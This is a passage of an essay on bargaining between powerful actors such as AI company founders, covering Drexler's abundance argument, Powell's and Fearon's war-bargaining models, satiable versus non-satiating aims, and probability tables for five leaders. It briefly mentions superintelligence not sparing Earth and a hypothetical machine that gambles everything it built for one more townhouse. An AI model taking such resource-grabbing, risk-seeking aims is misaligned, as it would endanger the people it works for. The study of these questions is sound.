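An observer can test whether a conclusion relies too heavily on stated motives by crossing out everything the founder has said and seeing whether the conclusion still holds. The conclusion about Ruth mostly does, because it depends on her gifts and her voting rights. But the $60 billion price of the map is only her own estimate, so someone else should check it.

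Ruth's motive cannot be inferred from her wealth alone. If she must be greedy because nobody needs $20 billion, then so must an heir who inherited $20 billion yesterday and has not yet decided what to do with it.

A modest life can also mislead, because we can't tell what people would do with an option they have never had. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, an essay mainly about machines, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky notes that a friend may seem to have no wish to rule the universe, but nobody has ever offered it to them.

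Readers can tell from an argument's examples whether it generalises from famous cases. If an argument about founders mentions Zuckerberg and Musk but nobody like Curtis Priem, who sold or gave away all his Nvidia shares, it is only about founders who stayed.

One refusal also doesn't prove much. If Ruth turned down $30 billion five years ago for a company now worth about $180 billion, she may have thought the price was too low, as Zuckerberg may have when Yahoo offered to buy Facebook. Accepting an offer is also weak evidence, since Demis Hassabis sold DeepMind and went on pursuing the same goal.

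### Why very large gains might make people share

AI could make the amounts on offer far larger than Ruth's. The engineer Eric Drexler argues in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2018), a talk at an effective altruism conference, that this would make sharing more attractive than conflict. Suppose two parties each own half of everything. If total wealth grows by 50% and one party takes 90% of it, the other has only 30% of what it had before. If total wealth grows a thousandfold, the party left with 10% still has 200 times what it had before.

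The party that takes 90% also gains less than it might expect. With logarithmic utility, settling for half would give it 41% of the utility gain from taking 90% if growth is 50%, but 92% if growth is thousandfold. Trying to take more creates conflict, in which a party could lose everything it hoped to win. Drexler concludes that each party does best by aiming for a division that the others find reasonably fair.

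The next table shows how likely a party must be to win 90% of the total before it should refuse a guaranteed half.

| γ | 50% growth, loser gets none of it | Thousandfold growth, loser gets none of it | Any growth, loser gets 10% of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29% | 56% | 50% |
| 1 | 41% | 92% | 73% |
| 2 | 53% | Over 99.9% | 90% |

The argument works well for parties with γ of 1 or more if the loser misses out on the growth. It fails if the loser still gets a tenth of the total, because the amount of growth then makes no difference. Large gains therefore encourage sharing only when a fight puts them at risk. For a party with γ = 0, the required chance never rises above 56%, however large the gains.

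Drexler's later essay, also called *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, gives a reason to think that real people would be more willing to share than the logarithm implies. Someone living on $100,000 a year would care far more about doubling that income than about getting $200 million a year instead of $100 million, but the logarithm gives both doublings the same value.

The essay also assumes that the parties make one decision about the whole increase. If they instead divided the gains after every 50% of growth, a thousandfold increase would take about 17 rounds, and each round would look like the first column of the table.

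Rank is a partial exception to the argument. In Drexler's talk, billionaires stay on top and build starships while the world's poor have only orbital spacecraft. That should satisfy people who want to keep their rank, but not those who want to overtake others. According to the essay, the desire for power over others is still a problem. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler adds that abundance affects only the motive for conflict. The parties would still need to know that they could defend themselves and that nobody was preparing to attack.

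### When one side wants security and the other wants volume

People with different aims can sometimes strike a better deal than people who want the same thing. Forethought imagines one group that wants a pleasant, fairly ordinary utopia and another that wants as much happiness as possible. The first group could take the Milky Way and the second could take all the other galaxies within reach, and both would get almost everything they wanted.

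Suppose one party gets 99% of what it wants from 1% of all resources, while the other values every unit equally. If they fight over everything with equal chances of winning, each can expect about half of what it wants. If the first takes a secure 1% and the second takes the rest, each gets 99% of what it wants. The first party gives up resources it hardly values in return for security.

The satiable party can bargain for a small share even if it is weak. If it has a 1% chance of winning a fight, the other party can expect 99% of everything by fighting, so on average the other party loses nothing by giving up 1% instead. But if the satiable party has no chance of winning and the other party would lose nothing by fighting, the satiable party has nothing to bargain with. Yudkowsky compares a plea for a tiny share to asking Bernard Arnault, who has $170 billion, for $77, which Arnault could easily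 afford but has no reason to pay.

A little goodwill could be the reason. Bostrom and colleagues describe a planner who cares mostly about people who want to eat meat, and only slightly about animals. The planner permits factory farming when poor, because it makes meat cheap, but discourages it when rich enough. Someone who values every unit of resources equally would give some up only if the goodwill were worth more to them than those resources, which is more likely when the request is small.

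Two parties that both value every unit equally have less to gain from a deal, though they can still avoid the cost of fighting. In Powell's model, a side that wins with probability p, in a fight that destroys a fraction d of the prize, should accept any share above

p(1 − d).

If one side has a 60% chance of winning and fighting would destroy 10% of what is at stake, that side should accept any share above 54%, and the other side any share above 36%. Any division that gives each side more than this is better for both than fighting. A leader with unlimited aims may therefore refuse half but accept 55%.

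### What can break a deal

Both sides may expect to win. If each thinks it has a 60% chance in the last example, each will demand at least 54%, and the demands will add up to at least 108%. The political scientist James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives hidden information as one of two main reasons why states fail to find a bargain that would avoid war. Each side knows more than the other about its own strength and has reason to exaggerate it. AI makes this worse, according to *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, because satellites can photograph a data centre but can't show what the AI inside it can do.

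Fearon's other reason is that states may be unable to make promises the other side can trust. Suppose two equally strong companies agree to share a market equally, and a fight would destroy 10% of its value. Each prefers its half to the 45% it would get on average by fighting. But if one company would have a 90% chance of winning a fight next year, it could then demand at least 81%, leaving the other with 19% at most. The company that expects to fall behind should fight now unless something will hold its rival to the agreement. Powell finds that large, rapid shifts in power are a common cause of war.

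Courts can enforce contracts between companies, at least until one becomes too powerful for them, but nobody can enforce agreements between states. The essay on AI and war estimates that a country that builds superintelligence alone has a more than 50% chance of gaining a decisive advantage over all others. It suggests that reliable lie detection and AI that refuses to help its own country dominate others might help. Forethought is more hopeful and thinks superintelligence could make contracts impossible to break.

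A deal is also difficult when one side's success is the other's failure. Forethought gives the example of two people who both value worship but follow different gods, and who have less to trade with each other than either has with someone who cares mainly about the environment. Opponents can still sometimes compromise. *Gains from Trade through Compromise* describes a dispute between conservationists and people who want to end the suffering of wild animals. If they remove the suffering animals that matter least to the conservationists, each side might be guaranteed 60% of what it wants, instead of having a 50% chance of getting everything.

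Threats are more dangerous, because someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat many of them unless an animal lover paid. The animal lover loses whether they pay or not, so being able to bargain with such a person can leave them worse off than having no contact.

Finally, some people may like risk. Someone with a negative γ seeks out fair bets because each extra dollar is worth more to them than the last. *All About Concave and Convex Agents* describes an extreme hypothetical case in which a machine risks everything it has built for a tiny chance of taking one last townhouse.

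A guaranteed share is the wrong offer for someone who loves risk, but a lottery might work. Two such rivals could toss a coin weighted by their relative strength and let the winner take everything, which would spare them the damage of a fight.

A cautious person can also trade with a risk-lover. In the same essay, two friends will either both have 10 gold coins or both have 40, with equal probability. They agree that the risk-lover will give the cautious one some coins if they turn out poor, and the cautious one will give the same number back if they turn out rich. Suppose the gift is five coins, the cautious friend has logarithmic utility and the other's utility is the square of their wealth. The pact then raises the guaranteed sum each would accept in place of the gamble, from 20 coins to about 23 for the cautious friend and from about 29 to 32 for the risk-lover. But as one reader pointed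 out about such bargains, once the outcome is known, whoever owes coins has no further reason to pay.

### Five leaders at once

An agreement among several companies may need every leader's consent, and even if most leaders are easy to satisfy, the group may well include one who isn't. Suppose five leaders each independently have a 30% chance of having non-satiating aims. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. If each has only a 10% chance, the figure is still 41%.

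The chance that at least two leaders have such aims is 47% in the first case and 8% in the second. This chance may matter more, because one leader who wants volume can often make a deal with four who want security, but two who want volume would want the same resources.

The leaders' aims are unlikely to be independent, however, because the same investors, markets and beliefs about AI helped select all of them. In every row of the table, each leader has a 30% chance of non-satiating aims, but the rows differ in how closely the leaders' aims are linked. The middle row assumes selection is equally likely to have been strong, giving every leader a 50% chance, or weak, giving every leader a 10% chance.

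| How the leaders' aims are related | At least one has non-satiating aims | All five do |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 83% | 0.2% |
| Partly shared selection | 69% | 1.6% |
| All five always alike | 30% | 30% |

A positive correlation makes groups with no such leader and groups full of them both more likely. A negative correlation would do the opposite. If each of five leaders had a 10% chance of being this kind of leader, and one such leader always kept out others like them, the chance of having one in the group would rise from 41% to 50%.

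Such a leader need not cause conflict, since wanting more is different from being willing to take it from others. Suppose each leader has a 30% chance of having non-satiating aims, and one in five leaders with such aims would break an agreement to get more. Each leader then has a 6% chance of being willing to break the agreement, and the chance that at least one of five independent leaders would is 27%. If inspections and penalties deterred half of the leaders who would otherwise break it, that chance would fall to 14% without any change in their aims.
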